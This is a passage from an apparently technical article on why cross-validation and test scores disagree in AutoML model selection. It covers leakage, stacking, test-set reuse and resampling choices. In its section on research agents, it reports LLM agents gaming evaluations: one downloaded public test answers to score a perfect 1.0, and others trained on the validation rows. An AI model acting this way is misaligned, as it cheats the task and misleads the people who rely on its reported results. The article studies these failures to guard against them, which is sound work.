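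More training data sometimes increases error. In the same study, about 14% of the learning curves on 72 datasets either rose somewhere or were not convex. This was rare for tree ensembles but happened on 38% of the curves for linear discriminant analysis (a linear classifier), with an error peak where the number of training rows roughly equals the number of features. On a table with 300 rows and 240 features, five-fold cross-validation trains on 240 rows at a time, so it would score that classifier almost exactly at its peak error. These figures are for default settings, and nobody knows yet how far tuning would smooth the curves.

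One can check for this cause by scoring the two leading candidates on the same rows with 5 folds and again with 20. If the gap between them narrows or reverses as the fold models get more training rows, refitting on all the rows may well reverse their ranking.

### Information from the scoring rows reaches the training step

Leakage makes the cross-validation score too good. If the user set the test rows aside before the leaky step, the test score stays accurate and a gap appears between the two scores. If the leaky step ran on the whole table first, both scores are too good and they agree, so agreement doesn't prove that there was no leakage.

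The classic case comes from gene-expression data, with fewer than 100 samples and thousands of features. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes how Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) re-examined an earlier analysis that had used all the samples to choose genes before running leave-one-out cross-validation. The cross-validated error was close to zero, but the error on samples that had played no part in choosing the genes was 15 to 20 points higher. Ambroise and McLachlan could even get a cross-validated error of zero after scrambling the class labels, when there was nothing to learn.

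Cross-validation scores are too optimistic when features are selected on the full dataset first. With 60 samples and 5,000 features of pure noise, the strongest feature will correlate with the outcome at nearly 0.5 by chance. That correlation is computed partly on the samples that cross-validation later holds out, so the feature appears to predict them too. Repeating the selection inside every fold, using only the training samples, removes this bias.

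Scaling and filling in missing values can also leak information if the averages use all the rows. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that steps that estimate something from the training data, such as a column mean, belong inside the folds, while steps that treat each row separately, such as taking a logarithm, cannot leak. They also warn that a user who tries several ways of handling missing values by hand and keeps the one that scores best is doing tuning that goes uncounted.

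Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much each type of leakage raises AUC by running clean and leaky versions of the same five-fold cross-validation on up to 2,047 two-class datasets.

| Leaky step | Datasets | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling with all rows | 2,047 | 0.000 |
| Feature selection with all labels, few features per row | 72 | 0.001 |
| Feature selection with all labels, over one feature per ten rows | 49 | 0.018 |
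| Target encoding with all labels | 1,208 | 0.021 |
| Copying rare-class rows before splitting, 2,000 rows | 206 | 0.069 |
| Copying rare-class rows before splitting, 50 rows | 206 | 0.247 |

Scaling hardly matters, although textbooks warn about it most. Even at 50 rows, it added only 0.005. The harmful steps either use the outcomes or put copies of a row on both sides of the split. Target encoding, for instance, replaces a category such as a postcode with the average outcome of its rows. If a postcode has only one row, its code is that row's outcome, so the model is given the answer.

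According to Roth, a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan found 294 papers in 17 fields with results that leakage had invalidated, and their running list of such papers had reached 648 across 30 fields by mid-2024. These counts don't show how common leakage is, because they include only papers that somebody checked.

AutoML software normally fits its own preprocessing inside the folds, so leakage usually comes from something the user did to the table beforehand. A good test is to shuffle the outcome column of the raw data, rerun everything, including the data preparation, for one fixed candidate, and repeat this a few times. If there is no leakage, the average score should fall to chance. The test doesn't work with a whole search, because the best of many candidates beats chance even on shuffled outcomes.

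Scrambling misses columns that reveal the outcome indirectly, such as a billing code that the hospital adds only after a readmission. Such a column raises both scores, so the problem appears only when the model is in use. EvalML's *Avoiding Overfitting*, a guide to an open-source AutoML library, describes an automatic warning for these columns. Checking columns one at a time is not enough, though. In a case study with planted leaks, *bioLeak* (2026) found leaky features only by scanning several columns together. The planted features accounted for 47% of the gap in AUC between the leaky and guarded analyses, and the rest came from differences in how the analyses selected features and split the data.

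### Stacking can pass labels between layers

Stacking can leak outcomes between folds even when it uses out-of-fold predictions. For example, the prediction for row 7 may come from a first-layer model that trained on row 12. When the second layer holds out row 12 and trains on row 7, one of its inputs already depends on row 12's outcome.

In an extreme example, the data has ten rows, five positive and five negative, and the first-layer model ignores the features and predicts the share of positives among its training rows. Under leave-one-out cross-validation, it predicts 4/9 for every positive row and 5/9 for every negative row. A second-layer decision tree learns to label predictions below one half as positive, which classifies all ten rows correctly, even in the tree's own cross-validation. On new rows, the first layer predicts one half every time, so the tree does no better than chance.

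Real folds hold many rows, and balancing the classes across folds removes most of this signal. Early stopping is another cause. AutoGluon's developers explained in 2020 that a model that stops training when its error on the held-out fold is lowest has slightly fitted that fold, and that each further layer can amplify the effect. *PSEO* (2025) describes a related failure, in which a lower-layer prediction very close to the training outcomes dominates the layer above. In each case, the stacked model's validation score is too high, and its test score can be lower than that of a plain first-layer model.

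Since version 1.0.0, AutoGluon has tested for overfitting from stacking with a procedure called dynamic stacking. By default, it sets aside one ninth of the training rows, runs a trial fit with stacking on the rest, and compares the models on the held-out rows. The trial takes a quarter of the time limit. If the trial shows this overfitting, AutoGluon turns stacking off for the real fit. With 300 training rows, however, one ninth is 33 rows, so the test can detect only severe overfitting. Users who still see a large validation–test gap in stacked models can reserve some rows solely for scoring models and setting ensemble weights.

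Stacking seems safe on average. Roth predicted that leakage would make the score optimistic, but found it slightly pessimistic. However, an average over many datasets can hide a few failures, which AutoGluon's reference page describes as drastic when they occur.

### Rows that are not independent

Cross-validation with random folds assumes that the scored rows are unrelated to the training rows. Suppose the 300 rows are 60 patients with five visits each. The chance that all five of a patient's visits land in the same fold is about 0.1%, so almost every scored row has another visit by the same patient in the training data. A model can then score well by recognising patients, which doesn't help with new ones. If the user also picked the test rows at random, the test score is inflated too. If the test set contains only new patients, the cross-validation score looks much better than the test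 score, and the test score is the better guide to how the model will perform on them.

Duplicate rows can also change the ranking of models, because flexible models are better at memorising. When Roth copied scoring rows into the training data, AUC rose for all six algorithms he tried, but by different amounts. An unrestricted decision tree gained 0.011 more than logistic regression with 5% duplicates, and 0.064 more with 30%. A search on such a table will tend to pick models that memorise, whereas a more careful choice of folds would have led to a different model.

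This kind of overlap doesn't trigger an error message, but *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists unusually high accuracy and a lack of confusion between classes among its signs. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examined benchmarks for models that read microscope slides. On two of them, the highest reported accuracies came with training data that shared over 90% of the test cases. This doesn't prove that the overlap caused the high scores, since the benchmarks also differ in difficulty.

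Scoring the same candidates twice, once on random folds and once on folds that keep each patient together, shows whether shared patients inflate the cross-validation score. If the scores are clearly lower on the second set of folds, the random folds inflated them. This check requires a patient identifier, and even a good one can miss copies. *bioLeak* reports near-identical gene-expression samples in different studies, probably from the same patients, which remained split between training and test data even when the analysis held out whole studies. It therefore helps to search for nearly identical rows as well as repeated identifiers.

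Time creates the same problem. With random folds, a model that predicts March has been trained on data from April, but a deployed model is trained only on the past. Roth measured the effect by comparing random folds with training on earlier rows and scoring on later ones, keeping the training sizes equal. On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, random folds scored 0.023 higher in AUC on average, although they were ahead on only 57% of the datasets. They had no such advantage on 92 tables of currency prices, which he used as a control. The harm depends on whether the pattern changes over time, as it does with fraud.

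AutoGluon's current version can build its folds from patients or from blocks of time if the user names the column that identifies them. But with time blocks, a model may train on blocks that come after the one it is scored on unless the user also asks for forward-only validation.

Row order can instead lower the cross-validation score. In the EvalML bug report *Poor performance on diamond dataset*, a user ran a model search on a table of diamonds and got a negative R² for every model. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.) The file listed the diamonds from cheapest to most expensive, and the software split it into three folds without shuffling.

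Suppose the rows are sorted by price, from 1 to 300, and split in that order into three folds. The last fold then holds prices 201 to 300, and a tree model trained only on prices up to 200 can predict at most 200. Its R² on that fold is −3.1 at best. Similarly, the model tested on the lowest-priced fold can't predict below 101, so even perfect predictions in the middle fold would leave the average at −1.7. Shuffling the rows before splitting them fixed the search.

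Rerunning with shuffled rows is therefore a quick check. The shuffled score is the right one if the row order is an accident of how the file was saved, but it is misleading if the rows are in time order. EvalML also flags a candidate when the standard deviation of its fold scores exceeds 0.2 times their mean. On small tables, chance alone can trigger this flag, because at 80% accuracy, folds of six rows would reach that level about half the time.

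### A test set from somewhere else

A held-out set drawn at random from the same table differs from the rest of the table only by chance, but a test set from a later year or another hospital can differ systematically. Suppose model A relies on a blood test that the first hospital runs on one make of machine, while model B uses mostly age and previous admissions. At the first hospital, A has an error of 18% and B has 19.5%. At a second hospital, where the machine reads higher, A might have 27% and B 21%. Each ranking is correct for that hospital's patients, so the user has to decide which patients the model is for. The cross-validation error is usually lower than the error on such a test set, and further splits of the first hospital's data will never reveal the problem.

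A classifier can help check whether the development and test data differ. The recipe in csvfit's *Adversarial Validation* drops the outcome column, labels each row as development or test, shuffles the rows together, and trains a model to predict the label. An AUC near 0.5 means that the model found no difference, and if the AUC is much higher, the most important features show where the data differ. With 300 development rows and 100 test rows, chance alone can produce an AUC of up to about 0.57. Because the recipe excludes the outcome, it cannot detect a change in how the features relate to the outcome.

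### The same predictions scored in different ways

Two scores can differ even when the data are clean and the models identical. For example, software can average AUC over folds or compute it once on the pooled out-of-fold predictions. Suppose that in the first of two folds, the positives get 0.9 and 0.8 and the negatives 0.4 and 0.3. In the second, whose model gives lower probabilities, the positives get 0.35 and 0.25 and the negatives 0.10 and 0.05. Each model ranks the rows in its fold perfectly, so the average AUC is 1. Pooling also compares positives in one fold with negatives in the other, and the AUC falls to 13/16, or 0.81.

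AutoGluon pools the predictions from all folds before computing the AUC, which means comparing predictions from different models. The test set involves no such comparison, so a pooled cross-validation AUC tends to be lower than the test AUC. In the worst case, the model from the stacking example, which predicts the share of positives, has a pooled AUC of 0 over ten leave-one-out folds, although its real AUC is 0.5. Averaging the AUCs of the separate folds avoids this, but the AUC is undefined for a fold with no positive cases. Computing both the pooled and the averaged AUC takes a minute and shows whether pooling is the cause of the gap.

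AutoGluon's *best* preset averages its fold models to make test predictions, but each out-of-fold prediction comes from just one of them. The average is usually more accurate, so this alone can make the test score better than the validation score.

Early stopping on the fold that also supplies the score works in the opposite direction. In Roth's experiments it raised AUC by 0.008 on average, with gains on 76% of datasets. The effect is small, but it favors boosted trees and neural networks over linear models, and that is enough to reorder close candidates. You can check for this by fixing the number of training rounds at a typical value from the first run and scoring the candidates again.

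Tuning the cut-off on the validation rows also inflates the validation score. AutoGluon's code skips this step below 50 validation rows to avoid overfitting, and below 10,000 if the metric is accuracy, which rarely improves with tuning. It therefore does tune the cut-off with 300 rows and balanced accuracy. If the validation and test scores are close for AUC but not for balanced accuracy, the cut-off is the first thing to check, because AUC does not depend on it.

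The two scores sometimes differ because they use different metrics. For example, a search may rank its candidates by AUC while the user counts mistakes on the test set. Roth compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 datasets under six common metrics, and on 31% of them the winner depended on the metric. Some of those were surely near-ties, since changing only the random seed reversed the winner about 10% of the time in his data. Even so, the first step in checking a reversal is to compute both scores with the same metric and code.

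## What happens when the held-out score is also used to choose?

A test set gives an unbiased score only as long as no decision depends on it. Model B made 17 mistakes on the 100 held-out rows and model A made 21. If the user drops A for that reason, the test rows become a second, small validation set, and B's 17% is no longer an unbiased estimate of its error. B was chosen partly because those particular rows suited it, and A might have made fewer mistakes on another 100.

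People often use the held-out score to choose a model without noticing. For example, a user who dislikes the test score might rerun the search with another random seed and keep whichever final model did better on the test rows. The choice then depends on those rows, even though no model trained on them.

### A few finalists or a whole search

The size of the error depends mainly on how many models are compared. Suppose they are all equally good, and for any two of them, only one is right on 20 out of 100 test rows. The best test accuracy is then too high, on average, by the following amounts.

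| Models compared on the 100 test rows | Best score too high by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 7.1 points |
| 250 | 8.9 points |

With two finalists, the bias is less than half the standard error of a score on 100 rows, which is about 4 points. Using the test rows to choose also gives the user more evidence about which model is better. Weighting each model's cross-validation and test errors by their row counts gives 18.8% for A and 18.9% for B, so the two are practically tied. Choosing between two or three finalists on the test rows is reasonable for someone who wants the better model and doesn't need an unbiased estimate of its error.

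The trade-off is much worse if a search scores every candidate on the test set. The search then chooses among many more models, and a search guided by these scores also adapts to the test rows.

### An AutoML tool that chose on its test rows

Zhang and Zhao found that their own AutoML tool, Orcetra, also used the held-out score to choose models. The 1,661-line program tries a fixed set of standard models, then searches at random over models and settings. They compared it with AutoGluon and FLAML on 513 OpenML datasets, with a nominal limit of 60 seconds per dataset. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, and the rest were ties. In a direct comparison with FLAML, the p-value was below 10⁻⁴⁵.

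Two faults in the comparison favoured Orcetra. Its search fitted every candidate to the training rows, scored it on the test rows, and reported the best test score. AutoGluon and FLAML chose their models on training data and used the test rows once. Orcetra also checked the time limit only before starting a new candidate, so a slow fit could run far past it. Orcetra took a median of 120 seconds per dataset, against 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. The tiny p-value does not rule out these faults as the cause, because it only shows that Orcetra won consistently, and a fault that affects every dataset produces consistent wins.

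Zhang and Zhao then reran the comparison on 143 of the datasets. This time Orcetra chose its model on a validation split taken from the training rows, refitted it on all the training rows and scored it once on the test rows. A separate process enforced the deadline, and each system got an equal share of the machine. Orcetra's win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, against 28.0% for FLAML and 27.3% for AutoGluon. It beat FLAML on 73 datasets and lost to it on 62, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

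To separate the two faults, they scored the candidates of each new search on both the validation rows and the test rows. They could then compare what Orcetra would have reported on 104 datasets under different rules, with everything else the same.

| Rule for Orcetra | Orcetra wins | AutoGluon wins | FLAML wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose on the test rows | 37.5% | 26.0% | 27.9% |
| Choose on the validation rows | 32.7% | 27.9% | 31.7% |
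| Choose on the validation rows, then refit on all training rows | 40.4% | 21.2% | 29.8% |

Choosing on the test rows raised Orcetra's win rate by 4.8 percentage points. Refitting on all the training rows, including those held out for validation, raised it by 7.7 points.

Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the remaining drop to unequal computing resources. The original run worked on four datasets at once on a 20-core machine, and every fit requested all the cores. Under that load, AutoGluon and FLAML tried fewer models to stay near the time limit, while Orcetra took longer. A later rerun of the regression datasets under a heavier load shows the effect. The other two systems did worse, and Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91 out of 131, although its own scores were identical on 117 of them.

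That attribution was inferred by subtraction, since no run changed only the computing share. It also fits poorly with an earlier 30-second comparison against FLAML alone, run one dataset at a time, in which the median times were nearly equal (30.0 and 31.3 seconds) and Orcetra still won 78.4% of the datasets. Choosing on the test rows must explain part of that margin, but 4.8 points is far too little to explain all of it.

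The bias was small. The best test score was on average 0.27 accuracy points higher than that of the validation-chosen model. The gap was zero on two thirds of the classification datasets and reached 3.25 points on one. The bound for the best of many noisy scores is 1.30 points, partly because it ignores the noise that candidates share and partly because it measures from the average candidate, while the 0.27 points are measured from one that was already well chosen. A bias this small can still decide many comparisons, since Orcetra's median lead over its better rival on the classification datasets was only 0.10 points in the original run.

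The median classification dataset had 6,000 test rows. If the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, as the noise does, the same search with 100 test rows would overstate accuracy by about two percentage points. This is only a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that the study's average understates the bias for small datasets.

The results come from one tool on one machine, with a single split per dataset. AutoGluon ran with its *medium* preset and without one of its neural networks. The version dated 10 August 2026 still has placeholders for three figures, labelled as pending the corrected run, so the corrected percentages may change.

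### How bad it could get

Theory allows far more damage than 0.27 points. Suppose the outcomes of 100 test rows are coin flips, and a user submits 200 sets of random predictions and sees the score of each. The best of the 200 will be right on about 64 rows, and the user can do much better by combining them:

1. Keep every set of predictions that scored above 50%.
2. Reverse every prediction in the sets that scored below 50%.
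3. Let all 200 sets vote on each row.

After the second step, each set is right on about 54% of the rows. The errors of different sets are nearly independent, so the majority vote is right on about 87%. The user gets this result from 200 scores, without seeing any outcomes. On new rows, the vote would be right half the time.

The trick works because every score, even a useless model's, contains a little information about the test outcomes. In 2015, Blum and Hardt proposed a defence for competition leaderboards called the Ladder. It releases only the best score so far, rounded, and updates it only when a submission beats it. Of the 200 random submissions, only about five would beat the running best. For the rest, the user would learn only that the submission had not improved on it, and so could not tell which predictions to reverse.

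Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a stricter version that replaces the score with one bit, "improved" or "not improved". They prove a limit on how far the validation score can be from the true error:

1. Before the search, fix the maximum number of queries, say 50, and the maximum number of improvements, say seven.
2. For any possible sequence of answers, the training data and the searcher's own random choices determine which model the searcher ends up with. The list of possible models therefore does not depend on the validation rows.
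3. The first model always counts as an improvement. The other six improvements can fall among the remaining 49 queries in about 14 million ways, so there are at most N = 14 million possible models at the seventh improvement.
4. For one fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average over m rows is far from its true value. Adding up that chance over all N models gives a margin that holds whichever model the search reaches.

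The margin is

√(ln(2N/δ) / (2m)),

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. Bertran and colleagues divide a total of 5% equally among the seven improvements. With 5,000 validation rows, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement, where N is 1, and 4.7 points at the seventh. With 100 rows, the same formula gives 17 and 33 points. The Ladder still limits what a searcher can learn from a small test set, but its guarantee is too weak there to be of any use.

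### Heavily reused test sets in practice

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, provides a natural experiment on reusing held-out data. Contestants submit predictions for a whole test set. During the competition they can submit repeatedly and see their score on a public part of the set. They see their score on the private part only at the end, and that score decides the winner. If contestants adapted to the public part, their public scores should be better than their private ones.

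In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They found little sign of adaptive overfitting, even in a competition with more than 35,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In the four of these with the most submissions, the public and private scores of the top tenth of entries differed by at most about one percentage point, and in one of the four the private scores were higher.

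The closer analysis found traces of adaptation. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how large the gap between public and private accuracy should be if a submission's mistakes were split at random between the two parts of the test set. Large gaps were more common than this calculation predicted, especially among the best submissions. With nearly 200,000 test rows, however, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, so the effect can be real but too small to matter.

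Five of the 34 competitions had clearly larger gaps. One had a public test set of 90 rows, and two had private test sets of 100 and 209 rows. Another had about 4,000 rows from only seven people, and the fifth was not split randomly. Roelofs and colleagues treat these as outliers because the gap was smaller among the best entries, where adaptation should have made it larger. They suggest using at least 10,000 test rows to protect against adaptation. For anyone with a few hundred rows, the outliers are the relevant cases, because the reassuring result comes from much larger test sets.

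Roelofs and colleagues also compared scores rather than ranks, noting that when many contestants have nearly the same score, noise alone can change their ranks a great deal. Choosing by test score can therefore pick the wrong winner even without adaptive overfitting to the test set.

Also in 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection procedures. According to Bertran and colleagues, accuracy dropped noticeably on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over. Roelofs and colleagues add that the drop is hard to interpret because the new images may also differ from the old ones.

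There are several explanations for the gap between theory and practice. Similar models make similar mistakes, as the earlier comparison of image classifiers showed. Having many classes makes it harder to exploit a test set. Real analysts also don't use anything like the voting trick. Bertran and colleagues test another explanation, that the recipe chosen after a long search is usually a short list of familiar choices, such as model type and learning rate. A recipe that short cannot hold much information about particular validation rows.

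### Agents that see only a score

Language-model agents are convenient for testing this idea because a fresh agent has no memory of an earlier search. Bertran and colleagues had agents built on Claude Opus search for good models on eight datasets, and the agents saw only a validation score for each attempt. Another agent then described the winning recipe in at most 32 tokens (word fragments). A third agent had to rebuild the model from that description and the training rows, without any validation data.

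They repeated this each of the 41 times a search found a new best model. In 38 cases, the rebuilt model's validation score was at most 5% worse than the original's. A blank note gave results close to the search's first attempt, so the notes carried useful information. In separate runs, agents that received only the one-bit answer did as well on held-out data as agents that saw the full score, or slightly better, on all eight datasets.

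The proof alone gives weak support for using short notes. With 5,000 validation rows and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its bound for a 32-token note still allows a gap of about 20 points between validation and true accuracy. The main evidence comes from the experiments, where the gaps were small.

Agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues tried to make them. The agents were told only to maximise validation accuracy and were given the validation rows with their labels. On some datasets, the researchers also used far fewer validation rows, such as 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels. In 38 of 102 new best results, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Attempts to rebuild the result from 128-token notes failed in all 38 of these cases, but in only six of the other 64. A failed rebuild is therefore a good sign that a validation score is too good.

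The agents overfitted by training on the validation rows, which is leakage rather than the gradual adaptation that the theory describes. In the runs where agents had access only to scores, every validation set had at least 5,000 rows. Neither experiment covers a typical small AutoML run, where the search has access only to scores, computed on a few hundred rows.

### Research agents that pick their own submission

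The newest automated selectors are agents that enter Kaggle competitions. They write and run modelling code for hours or days, score each attempt and submit one. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) describes such an agent as a search policy that repeatedly modifies candidate solutions. The paper's best design raised the share of attempts that would have won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7% on a set of past Kaggle competitions from the benchmark MLE-bench.

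*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points when the agent made its final choice by test score instead of validation score. That is about as much as the whole gain from the better design, so the agents had often found a better solution than the one they submitted. But the figure overstates what a better choice could achieve, because the same test scores decided both the choice and the medal, and part of the gain was luck on those rows.

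AIRA2, an agent from Meta, is an attempt to close this gap. Hambardzumyan and colleagues split the labelled data once, at random:

- 80% for training, which the agents can see.
- 10% for search. The agents get a score on these rows but never see the labels.
- 10% for the final choice. Neither the agents nor the search use these rows.

A separate program computes all the scores, and the process doesn't use the competition's own test rows. Averaged over 30 competitions with three runs each, AIRA2 reached the 71.8th percentile of the human leaderboard after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72. When the agents instead chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, it reached the 56.8th and 56.3rd. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that the protocol added 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly less than the differences between these averages.

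Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame noisy evaluation when agents get worse over long runs, whereas earlier work had blamed overfitting. An attempt could be selected because its validation split happened to be easy, or because a bug in its scoring code produced a perfect score that no correctly scored attempt could beat.

The study's best evidence comes from comparing final choices made on the search rows with final choices made on the untouched 10%. If the agents had adapted to the search rows, choosing on those rows should have given worse test results. The difference was marginal, and test results kept improving over the 72 hours either way. With standard errors of more than three percentile points, the comparison could have missed a small effect.

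The large gain therefore came from the rest of the protocol, namely fixed splits, hidden labels and outside scoring. The experiment removed all three at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Changing splits may be the least harmful, because *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) found that drawing a new split for every candidate often improves the final model. However, its candidates were scored with correct code, and the agents' attempts sometimes were not.

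Hiding labels does not help if an agent can find them elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they checked the code by hand, they had concerns about five of the 11. In one case, the agent had downloaded the test answers from a public repository and looked them up, scoring a perfect 1.0 against a published best of 0.78.

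### When a separate selection set helps

AIRA2's split suggests a general recipe of searching on some rows and making the final choice on others. On a small table, this leaves fewer rows for the search, and the problem it is meant to fix is often absent.

If all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the candidates, the top-scoring candidate is still the best choice, even though its score is optimistic. The best estimate of each candidate's quality is then its score pulled part of the way towards the average, which narrows the leads but keeps the order the same. The winner's lead may still be very weak evidence that it is better.

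Some models gain an unfair advantage in selection if their scores are inflated more than others, whether by early stopping on the validation fold, ensemble weights fitted to the validation labels, or a bug in an attempt's scoring code. Scoring the models on fresh rows removes that advantage.

Suppose two models have true accuracies one point apart, and on 20% of rows one is right and the other wrong. The table shows how often three ways of choosing would pick the worse model. In the last column, a flaw in the search inflates the worse model's score by two points.

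| Rows | All rows, fair scores | A separate 20% of the rows | All rows, worse model inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 35% | 43% | 65% |
| 3,000 | 11% | 29% | 89% |
| 30,000 | Under 0.1% | 4% | Over 99.9% |

If the scores are fair, using a separate set makes the choice worse at every size, though the loss is minor on large datasets. With the flaw, using a separate set makes the choice better at every size, and the search's own scores become more misleading as rows are added, because they lead to the wrong model being chosen more reliably. The table also omits the harm from training on fewer rows, which is greatest on small datasets. Reserving 60 of 300 rows means that five-fold cross-validation trains each model on 192 rows instead of 240.

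AIRA2's results fit this picture. Its search and selection sets were the same size, so neither gave noisier scores than the other, and outside scoring had removed the worst causes of uneven inflation. However, the experiment did not measure how much performance the final models lost by not training on the 20% of the labels that the protocol held back. Orcetra's gain from refitting suggests that this loss can matter.

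A separate selection set is therefore likely to do more harm than good in a search over plain models on a few hundred rows. It is easier to justify when the candidates include stacked ensembles, models that use the scoring fold for early stopping, or code that an agent both wrote and scored.

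## Which changes to the search make the choice more reliable?

With 300 rows, holding some out for the final choice tends to make that choice worse, so any improvement has to come from better use of the rows the search already has. A user can score each candidate more carefully or rely less on the scores when picking a model.

### Repeating the cross-validation

Repeated cross-validation runs cross-validation several times, reshuffling the rows each time, and averages the scores. A search over 500 candidates takes 500 fits with a single holdout, 2,500 with 5-fold cross-validation, and 12,500 with 5-fold cross-validation repeated five times.

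In Schneider and colleagues' analysis of the reshuffling study, replacing a holdout with 5-fold cross-validation, which takes four more fits per candidate, lowered test regret by 0.58 percentage points. Repeating the cross-validation five times, which takes another 20 fits, lowered it by only another 0.15. Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 rows lowered it by 0.54.

Later repeats of cross-validation add little because they reuse the same rows, and the choice of rows is the largest source of noise. According to *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026), the split adds no noise to a k-fold score, to a first approximation. In two of its experiments, the split accounted for between 1% and 2% of the variance of a 5-fold score, and repeats can remove only that part. Repeats may help rank candidates more than these figures suggest, because noise from the rows largely cancels when two candidates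 are scored on the same rows, while noise from the individual fits may not.

Direct evidence supports repeating cross-validation on very small tables. *Beyond IID* (2026) presents BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, and compares five repeats of 5-fold cross-validation with a single 8-fold run on tables with fewer than 500 training rows. Repeating gave the better average rank in every comparison, even though each fold model trained on 80% of the rows instead of 87.5%. Some of the gain may come from averaging more models rather than from better selection, because the benchmark's conventional models predict by averaging their fold models, and repeating increased the number of fold models from eight to 25.

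Small tables are also where repeats are cheapest. At a tenth of a second per fit, 12,500 fits take about 21 minutes.

### Dropping weak candidates early

If the fits are slow, the search can save time by dropping a candidate after a few bad folds. Bergman, Purucker and Hutter (2024), in *Don't Waste Your Time*, tested two simple rules for this. Suppose the leader, the best candidate so far, made 3, 5, 4, 2 and 6 mistakes on five folds of 20 rows, for an average error of 20% and a worst-fold error of 30%. A new candidate makes five mistakes on the first fold, an error of 25%. The aggressive rule, which resembles SMAC's, drops it because its average so far is no better than the leader's average. The forgiving rule drops a candidate only if its average is no better than the leader's worst fold, so it keeps this one.

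Bergman and colleagues ran random search for one hour on 36 classification datasets, tuning random forests and small neural networks with 3, 5 or 10 folds. Under the forgiving rule, the search tried 2.7 times as many candidates on average as a full search without early dropping. It matched the full search's best validation score on about 34 of the 36 datasets, in roughly half the time. Under the aggressive rule, the search tried even more candidates but failed to match that score on nearly half the datasets. The rule dropped the full search's best neural network after a single fold about 40% of the time.

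With 10 folds, the forgiving rule raised the number of random forests tried from 610 to 2,528 and the number of neural networks from 706 to 1,607. A speedup of that size can leave time for a second or third repeat of the cross-validation, but not for going from one fit per candidate to 25. The speedup is probably smaller on small tables, because the score on a fold of 20 rows can easily be ten points worse than the average, and the forgiving rule then drops only very poor candidates.

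Trying more candidates doesn't guarantee a better model. The resulting gain in validation performance carried over to the test rows for random forests but not for the neural networks.

### A new split for every candidate

Most software scores all candidates on the same split. If the 100 validation rows happen to contain many patients whom overly simple models get right, every overly simple candidate benefits, and searching longer won't correct the mistake. Reshuffling draws a new split for each candidate, so a split's bias affects only one candidate. When many candidates are close to the best one, at least one of them will probably get a favorable split and win, but bad candidates get favorable splits too.

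Nagler and colleagues worked out the trade-off for large samples by treating each score as the true error plus Gaussian noise. The table gives their results when each split holds out 20% of the rows. The last column is the factor by which reshuffling multiplies the correlation between two candidates' noise.

| Scheme | Fits per candidate | Noise variance (5-fold = 1) | Correlation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
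| One holdout | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Five random holdouts | 5 | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Reshuffling changes a single holdout the most. It should hardly affect 5-fold cross-validation, which uses every row for scoring under any shuffle.

They also derived an upper bound on the expected regret, and reshuffling can lower that bound only if

σ / (2mη²) > e ≈ 2.72.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, m describes how steeply the true error rises away from the best settings, and η is the largest distance from any possible settings to the nearest candidate. The product mη² is roughly the extra error of a candidate that misses the best settings by η. If σ is 4 points and mη² is half a point, the ratio is 4 and reshuffling can help. If mη² is 2 points instead, the ratio is 1 and reshuffling cannot help. The constants in the bound are very loose, so the condition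 is less useful as a test than as a description of a search with noisy scores and many candidates almost as good as the best.

Reshuffling the data split for each candidate is a mistake if the noise is nearly the same across candidates. A fixed split then shifts all the scores together and keeps their order, while separate splits can change it. In simulations with one tuned setting, reshuffling helped when the error curve was flat and the candidates' noise was only weakly correlated.

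In the experiments on real data with AUC as the metric, random search reached about the same test performance with a reshuffled holdout as with standard 5-fold cross-validation, and the holdout needed a fifth as many model fits. Reshuffling the folds of 5-fold cross-validation made little difference, as the theory predicts. With log loss and few rows, however, reshuffling usually made the final model worse. A single confidently wrong prediction can dominate a log-loss score, whereas the theory assumes a more stable loss.

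Schneider and colleagues' 2025 reanalysis of these runs compared reshuffled with fixed splits. Across all metrics and validation schemes, reshuffling increased the odds of overtuning by 4% and its size by 5%. But for a holdout with AUC, reshuffling cut both by about a quarter and lowered test regret by 0.57 points, nearly the same as the average gain from switching to 5-fold cross-validation.

In that setting, reshuffling also made the winner's score 5.5 points more optimistic, because separate splits make the candidates' errors less correlated. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026), a study of medical images, likewise found that fixed holdouts tended to estimate performance more accurately than reshuffled ones. Reshuffling is therefore a good option for someone who has the compute for only one fit per candidate, tunes for AUC and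 does not plan to report the winning score.

### Passing over the top score

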